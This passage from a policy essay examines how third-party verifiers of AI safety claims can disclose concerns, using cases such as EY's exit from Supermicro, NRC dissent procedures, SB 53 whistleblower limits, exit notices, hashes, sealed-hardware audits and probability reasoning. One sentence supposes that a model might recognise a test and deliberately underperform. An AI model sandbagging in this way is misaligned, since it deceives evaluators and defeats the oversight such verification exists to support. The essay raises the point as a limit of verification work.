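After Enron collapsed, Congress told the SEC to write rules for lawyers who act for listed companies. In November 2002 the SEC proposed that these lawyers report evidence of serious violations up through the company, as far as the board if necessary. If that failed, the proposal would in some cases have required an outside lawyer to withdraw, tell the SEC that the reason was "professional considerations", and disown any filing the lawyer had worked on and believed to be false. Public Citizen (2003), a consumer group, supported the plan and argued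 that the SEC had the power to adopt it.

The New York City Bar Association objected that clients would shut lawyers out of any meeting where they might hear something worth reporting, leaving the lawyers unable to prevent the violation. It also argued that reporting to the board was enough, since directors facing serious personal consequences would be "foolhardy" to ignore a written warning.

Neither objection applies as strongly to AI verifiers. A company can get legal advice without telling the public anything, but it hires a verifier in order to publish the result, so a developer that denies the verifier access also loses the opinion it wanted. A developer could still grant some access but withhold the worst material, which is another reason for the verifier to report refusals of access. The argument about the board depends on directors having something to fear. Directors of a listed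 company that publishes false accounts plainly do, but it is much less clear what would happen to directors who ignored a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities.

In January 2003 the SEC adopted the rules on internal reporting, the only ones covered by Congress's 180-day deadline, and postponed the rest. It also proposed an alternative in which lawyers would have had to withdraw in fewer cases and the company, rather than the lawyer, would have told the SEC. New York Legal Ethics (2003) pointed out that the internal rules would stand alone if the SEC did nothing further, and the SEC never adopted either version. The adopted rules allow but do not require a lawyer to reveal confidences to the SEC to prevent serious financial harm, which left less need for a coded signal.

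### Ernst & Young leaves Supermicro

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, makes servers for AI data centres. In late July 2024, during its first audit of the company, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) told the board's audit committee that it was worried about governance, transparency and internal controls. The board formed a special committee to investigate. EY resigned on 24 October, before finishing the audit, and Supermicro disclosed this on 30 October.

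Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes EY's resignation letter. EY wrote that, because of new information, it could not go on relying on representations from either management or the audit committee, and that it was "unwilling to be associated" with the accounts management had drawn up. It added that it could no longer do the audit in line with the law or its professional duties.

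Most of EY's wording, though it sounds furious, comes from the SEC's definition of a reportable event, which covers an auditor that can no longer rely on management's representations or is unwilling to be associated with the accounts management prepares. EY added a reference to the audit committee, the outside directors who are supposed to protect the auditor from management. This told investors that EY did not trust the people it would normally complain to. Readers who knew the standard wording could spot the addition at once, and it revealed no confidential fact.

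The shares fell 33% that day, NBC New York reported in *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns after raising concerns*. This is about twelve times the average three-day fall in the study of reportable events. Investors already knew of three problems, and EY's letter made them all look more serious. A short seller, who profits if a share price falls, had accused the company of wrongdoing, its annual report was late, and federal investigators were reportedly looking into it.

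#### The special committee's reply

Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024) reported the special committee's findings on 2 December. The committee's only member was Susie Giordano, a lawyer who had joined the board in August to lead the investigation. Outside lawyers spent over 9,000 hours on it and forensic accountants over 2,500. They drew on more than 9 million documents, interviewed 68 witnesses and examined 52 sales. Fortune (2025) put the cost at $18.6 million.

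The committee concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation or the conclusions in its letter, and that it had no substantial concerns about the integrity of managers or the audit committee. It did find lapses. Supermicro had rehired nine people who resigned after an earlier accounting investigation, and it had signed a consulting agreement with one of them, its former finance chief, without first telling EY. The committee blamed the lapses in rehiring mainly on the current finance chief, though it found no bad faith, and recommended appointing a new one. Supermicro's shares rose more than 30%, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Super Micro Computer pops 30% after special committee finds no 'evidence'*.

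Investors now had two conclusions based on evidence they could not see. EY had given up a large client, which made its alarm credible, but it may also have been protecting itself from lawsuits. The committee had done far more work on the disputed questions than most auditors would, but the board under suspicion had appointed the committee's only member.

#### What the next auditor found

Supermicro announced in November 2024 that BDO would replace EY as its auditor. In February 2025 BDO gave a clean opinion on the accounts for the year to June 2024 and an adverse opinion on the internal controls. Supermicro did not have to restate its earlier accounts. EY's resignation was therefore poor evidence that the accounts were wrong, and an investor who sold on that assumption was probably mistaken. But BDO's opinion on the internal controls supported the complaint EY had made about them in July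 2024.

The question of integrity is less settled. The special committee reviewed 11 export sales selected by EY and saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around US export controls. In March 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against three people associated with the company over alleged export-control violations. Liang (2026) wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the company was not a defendant and appeared to have been the victim of schemes that deceived its compliance team.

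The charges are unproven and may concern different shipments, so they do not show that EY was right. But they weaken the committee's reassurance, because an honest investigator who had been deceived would also write "we saw no evidence." EY's exit established only that an auditor with inside knowledge had stopped trusting the people it dealt with. Investors had to guess the rest, and their guesses changed between October and December.

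### When the verifier's own staff disagree

A resignation reveals a verifier's conflict with the developer, but disagreements within the verifier usually stay hidden. International auditing standards require an audit firm to resolve differences of opinion before it dates its report, so investors never learn that a senior member of the team objected. METR was more open in November, when it said its estimate of Anthropic's pace was the view of most, but not all, of the people who worked on it.

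Disagreement is more informative when readers can't see the evidence. If only five people have seen the logs, one person's doubt may be the only criticism readers ever get. But knowing only that someone disagreed isn't much use, since readers can't tell whether the dissenter thought progress was faster or slower than the estimate. A dissent is useful when the dissenter states which conclusion they reject, in which direction they differ, and whether their reason lies in the hidden evidence.

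The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a formal procedure for employees and contractors who think the agency has made a mistake. The agency's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) describes each step. The procedure applies once the agency has settled its position, and staff who object to a draft use a separate non-concurrence process. An objector first talks to managers, then files a form that explains the agency's position, the objection and what could happen if the agency ignores it.

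A panel, normally of three experts, reviews the objection. The objector can nominate candidates, and the panel should normally include one of them. The objector's supervisor cannot chair the panel, and where possible its members should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel first agrees with the objector on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute a weaker objection. It is not supposed to consider the objector's motives or qualifications. Its report does not bind the senior official who decides, but that official has to give reasons in writing. Employees can appeal, but contractors can't.

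When the case closes, the objector can ask the agency to publish the file, and managers decide what to release. If a published objection concerns a rule open for comment, the official notice of the rule must mention the objection. An objector who wants confidentiality can file through a manager, though the agency warns that it may be unable to protect the objector's identity.

Outsiders use these records. In September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the agency, wrote to ask it for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on its current rules overhaul, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Without a formal procedure, these written objections might not exist.

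An AI verifier could copy most of this but not the timetable. The NRC aims to decide a case within 135 business days (27 weeks), and an appeal can add another 15 weeks. METR finished its whole assessment of Anthropic in 11 weeks. A verifier would need to hear a dissent in perhaps two weeks and publish it with the opinion. It would also need an outsider on the panel, under the same secrecy terms, because in an organisation of METR's size nearly everyone works with everyone else. It should let dissenters stay anonymous but warn them that colleagues and the developer will probably guess who they are.

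### What the law lets an AI verifier disclose

A verifier that signs a secrecy contract generally has to keep it even after leaving, so the contract largely determines how much it can disclose when it quits. American law makes some exceptions for reports to the government. Federal law protects an individual from liability under trade secrets statutes for disclosing a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. An SEC rule also forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. That rule could matter once AI developers sell shares to the public, because a false claim about a model might then mislead investors. But neither exception allows the verifier to tell the public or covers a danger that breaks no law.

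California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, goes further for a developer's own staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk" even if nobody has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, including a materially false statement by a large developer about catastrophic risk.

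The Institute for Law & AI states that California's AI safety law does not protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation, either for making reports or for helping government investigations. Legislators chose to leave them out. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier draft that covered contractors, and San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the last amendment narrowed the protection to employees. Legislators also removed the bill's provisions on third-party audits.

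Some contractors might still qualify as employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they do. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to check their contractors' practices because California defines "employee" broadly. The argument looks weak for METR's team at Anthropic. Its members have access much like an employee's, but METR employs them and Anthropic does not pay for their work.

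Even full coverage would leave verifiers exposed to the retaliation they have most reason to fear, which is losing access, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people from losing their jobs. California's general law might stop the Pell Institute from firing an employee who reported Dunmore AI, but it would not make Dunmore AI invite the Institute back. Employees' protection is also limited. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in an emergency, and the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. Legislators who want outside verifiers to speak up should extend the law to them and forbid developers from ending an engagement because of a report to an authority.

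### An exit notice agreed in advance

Until then, a verifier can write its own version of Item 4.01 into the contract. The two sides agree on a short list of sentences before the work starts, when neither knows which one would apply. If the verifier leaves, it picks the true one and publishes it within five working days. The developer can't then argue that the sentence reveals a secret, because it approved the wording in advance. The list might be:

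- "We ended the work for reasons unrelated to the claim or to the developer's conduct."
- "The developer ended the work."
- "The developer did not give us evidence that we needed."
- "We could not agree with the developer on what we could publish."
- "We can no longer rely on what the developer tells us."

If the Pell Institute published its disclaimer about the 60 missing logs and Dunmore AI then refused to let it continue, the notice would be simple. Here the Institute leaves before publishing anything:

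An invented example of a notice reads: "On 2 March we began checking Dunmore AI's claim about Dunmore 4's success rate in its network-intrusion test (Safety Summary, version 2.1, page 6). We stopped on 27 March without reaching an opinion because the developer did not give us evidence we needed, even after we raised this with its board on 16 March. We have not concluded that the claim is false, but nobody should cite our work as support for it. Our earlier opinion on Dunmore 3 still stands. We never comment on whether we have contacted an authority. Dunmore AI may add 200 words of its own below this notice but may not change the notice itself."

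The paragraph on meaning is there because Supermicro's investors had to guess whether EY thought the company's accounts were false. The sentence about authorities has to appear in every notice, even those about harmless departures, because otherwise its presence would tip off the developer.

The verifier should also publish a notice every time it ends an evaluation early, even if the reason is a staff shortage. If it published notices only when the reason was alarming, it would be under pressure to stay silent in doubtful cases. Two senior people should have to approve the most damaging statement, that the verifier can no longer rely on the developer, because a mistake could do great harm and lead to a lawsuit.

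A verifier that hopes to work for the developer again will be tempted to choose the harmless sentence. The developer has no reason to object, and outsiders cannot check the choice. The staff who did the work are best placed to catch this, so the contract should let any of them attach a dissent by choosing a different sentence from the same list.

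## Letting someone else check the hidden evidence

Readers can learn from a dissent or an exit notice that somebody with access was unhappy, but they can't use it to check who was right. A second reader, such as another verifier, a regulator or a committee of legislators, can review the evidence while it stays hidden from the public. Cryptography can also establish some facts about an evaluation without anyone reading the evidence. Most of these checks cover only what the verifier saw. If Dunmore AI withheld 60 logs from the Pell Institute, someone who rereads the institute's full report will find a note that the logs are missing but won't be able to read them.

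### A second reader

Another verifier can read the full report under the same secrecy terms and publish whether it agrees. METR did this for Anthropic's August Risk Report, and someone could do it for METR's own November assessment. Reviewing a report is much quicker than writing one, and it is a good way to catch weak reasoning or a redaction statement that understates what is missing, but not false data. METR relied on Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models, and a second reader would see the same scores.

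The second reader should write down a conclusion before seeing the first verifier's, because people who already know the answer tend to find the evidence for it convincing. If the developer also picks the second reader, the public gets two opinions from people the developer chose.

A regulator can do more, because it may have the power to demand missing evidence and fine a company that misled the verifier. The European Commission already receives the complete audits of large online platforms. The public still has to trust that the regulator reads them, understands them and is willing to act.

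Legislators can read secret material too. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, takes evidence from the intelligence agencies in private. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Prime Minister can have material removed from the committee's reports if publishing it would harm the agencies' work, but the report must then include a redaction statement saying that something was left out. The committee does not have to explain whether the missing material mattered.

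The committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report could work similarly. Politicians are well placed to judge whether a redaction protects the country or only the company, but they would need a technical adviser to judge whether AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration.

### Inspecting the verifier

An inspector can examine how a verifier works in general instead of rereading one report. The PCAOB does this for American auditors. It reviews a sample of each firm's audits and publishes Part I of its report, which covers failings in particular audits, such as an opinion the firm signed without enough evidence. Criticisms of the firm's quality control, its system for preventing such failings, go into Part II, and the PCAOB's 2026 procedures keep them out of Part I.

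The public does not see Part II at first. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the firm has 12 months to address the criticisms in it. They stay secret permanently unless the firm fails to satisfy the board, which then publishes them. Congress wrote this rule into section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed after Enron collapsed.

The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, and perhaps to be more open with inspectors. Fixing a problem late does not prevent publication, according to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, which accompanied the release of criticisms of Deloitte in October 2011. The board had made those criticisms in a May 2008 report, so investors relied on Deloitte's audit opinions for more than three years without knowing about them. Publication does not always solve the problem. Thomson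 Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* describes criticisms of both firms for the fourth year in a row.

A bigger weakness is that outsiders can't check the inspector. The four largest audit firms' inspection results have recently improved so much that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the reports astonishing. Either the firms have become much better, or a deregulatory SEC has made the board less strict. The blog concludes that any answer must be speculative because the board's internal processes are not public.

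Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a verifier's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Three months would be more sensible than 12 for this body, because a developer may replace its best model several times in a year, and a verifier with a serious fault could publish many opinions before anyone heard of it. The body could also release every criticism after a few years, whether or not the verifier had fixed the problem, so that outsiders could judge how strict it had been.

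### A public certificate based on a confidential report

Makers of smart cards and other security products use Common Criteria, an international standard that specifies who reads which document. The manufacturer writes a "security target" describing what the product should protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests the product and records its work in an evaluation technical report, which stays confidential. A certification body, often a government agency, reads that report, questions the laboratory and decides whether to issue a certificate.

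The public gets the certificate, a certification report and the security target. The manufacturer can publish a shortened security target, but it must fairly represent the full one. Buyers can see which version of the product the laboratory tested and under what assumptions.

Some outsiders need more than a published opinion. A company that builds a bank card around a certified chip has to know how to use the chip safely, so the laboratory that evaluated the chip can pass an abridged technical report to the laboratory that evaluates the finished card. An AI verifier could do the same for a hospital or bank that builds a product on a developer's model.

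The certification body's signature shows the public that someone other than the laboratory found the confidential report convincing, but not that either of them knew what to look for. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, showed that a cryptographic library on chips made by Infineon leaked information about secret keys to anyone with physical access and the right equipment. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 highest-level Common Criteria evaluations. Two sets of reviewers may miss the same flaw if they check for the same known attacks, which is a good reason to publish as much as possible even when the reviewers are competent.

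### What AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer remove text from the documents it must publish if that is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

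New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to give state officials access to their safety protocols on request, and developers could redact them only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the June text shows what the legislature was willing to demand but may not match developers' duties today.

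Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the European Commission's AI Office their full reports on the most advanced models, including any available reports from outside evaluators.

| Text | Grounds for redacting the public version | How long the developer keeps the full version | What officials get |
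|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Five years | Regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Mainly trade secrets, public safety, privacy and legal duties of confidentiality | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | The safety protocol on request, almost unredacted |
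| EU code of practice | Commercially sensitive information, and details that would weaken safeguards | At least ten years after release | The full reports, except where national security law forbids it |

California's rule would have improved on Anthropic's November redactions in one respect, because it makes the developer justify each redaction instead of giving one reason for all of them. But the rule covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law, not a verifier's report. Large developers must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they do not have to publish what those evaluators wrote.

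California officials also see less than their European counterparts. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law. Officials can see from a summary what the developer concluded, but they can't check whether the evidence supports it. The law does not require developers to routinely send the retained full text to anyone.

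#### The federal proposals

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the checking:

- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, independent verification organisations would evaluate models, and a developer would need approval before release.
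- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally.

Redaction rules matter most for the first two, because a regulator that relies on private verifiers can check their conclusions only if it sees their full reports. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would see the evidence themselves, but the public would still depend on what those evaluators chose to publish.

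The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its redaction rule and tighten it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. The White House is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Many of those auditors will probably finish their first reports before Congress decides who may read them.

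### A fingerprint of the full report

California makes developers keep the unredacted text, but a reader who sees it four years later may wonder whether anyone has changed it. A verifier can settle this for its own report with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The Pell Institute could use a hash as follows:

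1. It finishes its full report and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It runs the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which gives a code of 64 characters.
3. It prints the code in its public statement and has an outside service record the date.
4. It stores the exact file, and leaves a copy with someone independent.
5. When a court or committee later receives the file, it recalculates the code and compares the two.

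The random string stops people from guessing what is missing. Dunmore AI's model had eight successes across four families, with no more than four in any one, so there are only 85 ways the successes could be divided. If the institute published everything in its report except the four counts, anyone could try all 85 and see which one matched the code. With a long random string in the file, they would also have to guess the string, which is practically impossible.

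The institute can also calculate a separate code for each redacted passage, using a different random string for each. It could later release one passage for readers to check without revealing the rest.

If the codes match, whoever holds the file knows that the verifier had written exactly this text by the date on the record. Everyone else learns only that some file existed by then. The code does not show that the report is accurate, since the verifier could have made a code for a false report. But making one takes almost no effort, and it would let a parliamentary committee confirm that the report it received in December was the one the verifier had finished in October.

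### Running the test in sealed hardware

Some computer chips can run a program in a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this protected area to test a model when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the questions.

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The protected area then starts up, creates an encryption key and produces a signed statement identifying the software it is running. Once both sides have checked the statement, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The hardware runs the test and releases one overall result and a signed record linking it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. Users can later get a signed confirmation that the model answering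 them is the one that got that score.

This would suit Dunmore AI's redaction well. The program could release one line stating that no family had more than four successes, and readers would no longer have to take the Pell Institute's word for it. A developer might still cheat by repeating the test and publishing only the best result, so the log should record every run when it starts.

The prototype is far from handling a test like Dunmore AI's, in which a model spends up to two hours attacking a network. Schnabl and colleagues ran question sets on a small Llama model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Protected hardware produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to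 perhaps fivefold.

They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. The hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but people still have to judge whether a result for one is good enough for the other. A 7.5-point difference could easily matter near a danger threshold.

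Readers also have to trust the company that made the hardware, in this case Amazon. If the test ran on hardware from several makers, readers could choose which maker's signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model and the questions.

### Proving which model answered

A verifier who tests a model over the internet can't normally tell whether the developer has substituted a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a mathematical method for addressing this that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and can then supply a proof with each answer that the answer came from a model with that fingerprint. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

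Anthropic calls its prototype FlashProve. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip, so it would take about nine seconds for the same 1,000 tokens.

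Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model without a proof, but a verifier does not need a proof for every answer. Suppose the Pell Institute collects thousands of answers of about 1,000 tokens each, picks 50 at random and asks Dunmore AI to prove those. If Dunmore AI had used a different model for one answer in ten, the chance that the sample would include none of those answers is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At FlashProve's speed, Dunmore AI could produce the 50 proofs in about eight minutes, and the institute could check them in about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

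This would also help readers after the opinion comes out. The Pell Institute's opinion lapses if Dunmore AI retrains the model, but customers currently can't tell if it has. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proofs could show whether the running model is the one third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

The proof covers the model but not everything around it, so a developer could remove a safety filter or give the model new tools without changing the weights, and every proof would still pass. The Anthropic team used a proof-checking language to prove the protocol's main security guarantees. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the team does not promise that its paper, the proven protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

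### Why none of this shows that the test was a good one

Each of these techniques can establish that a particular file existed, that a particular program gave a particular result, or that a particular model wrote an answer. But people choose the program before applying the technique. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test before they load anything into the hardware, and the chip will sign the result whether or not the test is any good.

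If Dunmore AI had filled its test with attacks it knew its model was bad at, the hash would still match, the sealed hardware would still certify a 4% success rate, and FlashProve would still confirm that Dunmore 4 had written every answer. The claim would be correct but nearly worthless. The same would happen if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

Judging whether a test measures the right thing takes people who understand both the test and the danger, and they have to see the test questions. Technical proofs help them by settling factual matters first, so that a second verifier with only three days can use that time to examine the choice of tasks. The proofs help much less with the evidence behind METR's November assessment, because a chip can't certify what a researcher meant in an interview.

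### Releasing the evidence later

Delayed release opens the evidence to everyone, including critics whom neither side would have chosen. The verifier and the developer agree in the contract that a redacted passage will become public on a set date or after a specific event, such as the repair of a flaw or the retirement of a model. Publication should be automatic, because the developer could refuse if its permission were required. An independent body should therefore hold the text and decide any request for an extension.

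Software security teams have for years withheld the details of flaws until a set date. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. Since 2025 it has also announced within about a week that it has found a flaw, giving the product and the deadline but no technical details. An AI verifier could likewise publish a list of its redacted passages with a release date for each.

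A promise of later release can make a verifier more careful immediately, because it knows rivals will read its reasoning in a year. But the promise does little to help an insurer who has to set a premium now. If weapons knowledge may never be safe to release, the verifier should say so at the start and arrange for a second reader.

Forecasts are especially suitable for later publication. Anthropic had METR withhold forecasts of how future models would perform. Once those models have been out for a few months, the forecasts should be of little use to a competitor. Readers could then compare what METR had been told to expect with what happened, which would greatly help them decide how much to trust METR's next assessment.

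## Working out how far an opinion should change a reader's mind

An insurer that has to set a premium this year can't wait for a verifier to release its evidence, so it has to combine the verifier's opinion about a claim with what it already believed. In the standard method from probability theory, the insurer estimates how often the verifier would publish such an opinion if the claim were true, and how often if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the opinion shouldn't change the insurer's mind at all, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more it should.

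### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A water company thinks there is a 20% chance that Dunmore AI's claim is false. The Pell Institute is honest and competent but makes mistakes, giving a clean opinion on 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean opinion is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. The company's starting odds that the claim is true are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Multiplying by 4.75 gives 19 to 1, so a clean opinion lowers the chance that the claim is false from 20% to 5%.

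Some people find this easier to follow by counting. Of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and 200 are false:

| Opinion | True claims | False claims | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from a sound verifier | 760 | 40 | 5% |
| Modified, from a sound verifier | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| Clean, with a one-in-four chance that the verifier clears everything | 770 | 80 | 9.4% |
| Modified, with the same doubt about the verifier | 30 | 120 | 80% |
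| Clean, from a verifier that never modifies | 800 | 200 | 20% |

A modified opinion moves the water company from 20% to 80%, much further than a clean one does. The institute gives a clean opinion four times out of five, so the company already expected one and learns only a little from getting it. The example treats all modified opinions alike, but in practice an adverse opinion should move the reader further than a disclaimer, because a developer with a true claim may also refuse to hand over its logs, which can lead to a disclaimer.

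Doubt about the verifier weakens a clean opinion considerably. If there is a one-in-four chance that the institute clears everything, the share of false claims that get a clean opinion doubles from 20% to 40%, while the share of true claims hardly changes. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, describes a similar case in which an observation's likelihood ratio drops from about 13 to about 4 if the person reporting it lies one time in six. Doubt about whether the verifier clears everything doesn't weaken a modified opinion, because a verifier that did so would never have written one.

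A verifier that would give a clean opinion whatever it found tells readers nothing, however expert its staff or long its visit. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and shows that such a signal leaves every reader's beliefs unchanged. An unbroken run of clean opinions doesn't prove that a verifier is like this, since all the claims may have been true, so readers need to know what it would have done with a false one.

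### What silence means

Suppose Dunmore AI can suppress any opinion it dislikes. If the water company knows that the Pell Institute has finished its work and that Dunmore AI would have published a clean opinion, it can infer from the absence of a published opinion that the opinion was modified. The probability that the claim is false then rises to 80%, the same as if the company had read the opinion.

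Now suppose that only one developer in ten hires a verifier and nobody knows which ones do. Of 1,000 developers, 900 are silent because they never hired a verifier, and 180 of those have false claims. The other 100 hire a verifier, and 20 of them suppress a modified opinion, 16 of which concern false claims. In total, 196 of the 920 silent developers, or 21%, have false claims. This is barely above the 20% rate among those who never hired a verifier, because the 20 who suppressed an opinion are such a small share of the silent group.

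| Share of developers that hire a verifier | Chance that a silent developer's claim is false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 80% |

Verifiers should therefore announce each engagement when it starts, naming the claim and the date by which they expect to publish. Without a date, a developer can keep saying the work is unfinished. Announcing an engagement only once the result is known is useless, because the developer will allow it only when the result is good. If naming an unreleased model would reveal too much, the verifier can name just the company and the date.

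Announcements also reveal when a company has shopped around for a clean opinion. Suppose Dunmore AI secretly hires three verifiers, each as good as the Pell Institute and each making mistakes independently of the others, and publishes one clean opinion if it gets any. A false claim has a 49% chance of passing at least one verifier. A reader who sees the clean opinion and calculates a 5% chance that the claim is false should be at 11%. If the reader had known about all three engagements, and that two had ended in suppressed opinions, the right figure would be 93%. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on product ratings, reports that sellers have more reason to shop around when outsiders can't see their applications. The published ratings can then be too favourable on average even if every rating agency is unbiased.

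Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. They worry that readers could be reassured just by knowing that a review took place. By the arithmetic above, readers should take a review with unpublished findings as a warning, though its strength depends on why developers block findings. If Dunmore AI would also block one clean opinion in five for innocent reasons, such as a dispute over trade secrets, silence raises the chance of a false claim to 47% instead of 80%. A developer with a good result and a real secret therefore benefits from letting the verifier publish at least the conclusion.

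The main objection to compulsory announcements is that developers may respond by hiring no evaluators. Dranove and Jin cite a similar argument about drug companies, which might run fewer studies of side effects if they had to publish them all. Some developers probably would respond this way, but if every engagement were public, readers could at least see which developers had hired no one. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good findings. If so, a developer's decision not to hire anyone is mildly bad news.

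### Why silence should unravel, and why it often doesn't

Economists worked out in the early 1980s that under certain conditions nobody can gain by staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can withhold it but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

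With opinions, the unravelling would start when developers with clean ones published them. Developers with mildly qualified opinions would then publish too, so that nobody thought theirs were adverse. Even without a law requiring publication, this would continue until only those with the worst opinions stayed silent, and everyone would know that silence meant a bad opinion. Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it.

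Both results assume that the reader knows there is something to withhold. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can detect when the salesman is holding data back. Milgrom suggested dropping this assumption by making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but did not explore the idea. In 1985, Ronald Dye published a model in which the seller may have no information, so a seller with bad news can pretend to have no information either. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) explains that the seller in Dye's model reveals more as it becomes likelier to have evidence, and reveals everything, as in Grossman's example, when it is certain to have evidence. AI developers move closer to that case when they announce evaluation engagements, because readers then know that the developers are more likely to have evidence.

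Publication can also be costly, most obviously when it reveals trade secrets. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat both this problem and Dye's as a disclosure cost that only the sender knows, with having nothing to disclose equivalent to an infinite cost. They also show that a disclosure cost does not necessarily keep any seller quiet, contrary to common belief. If terrible outcomes are common enough, a seller with a mediocre result may pay a moderate cost rather than let buyers group it with sellers whose results are terrible. That could apply to AI, where the worst possibilities are extreme, but only if readers assume the worst.

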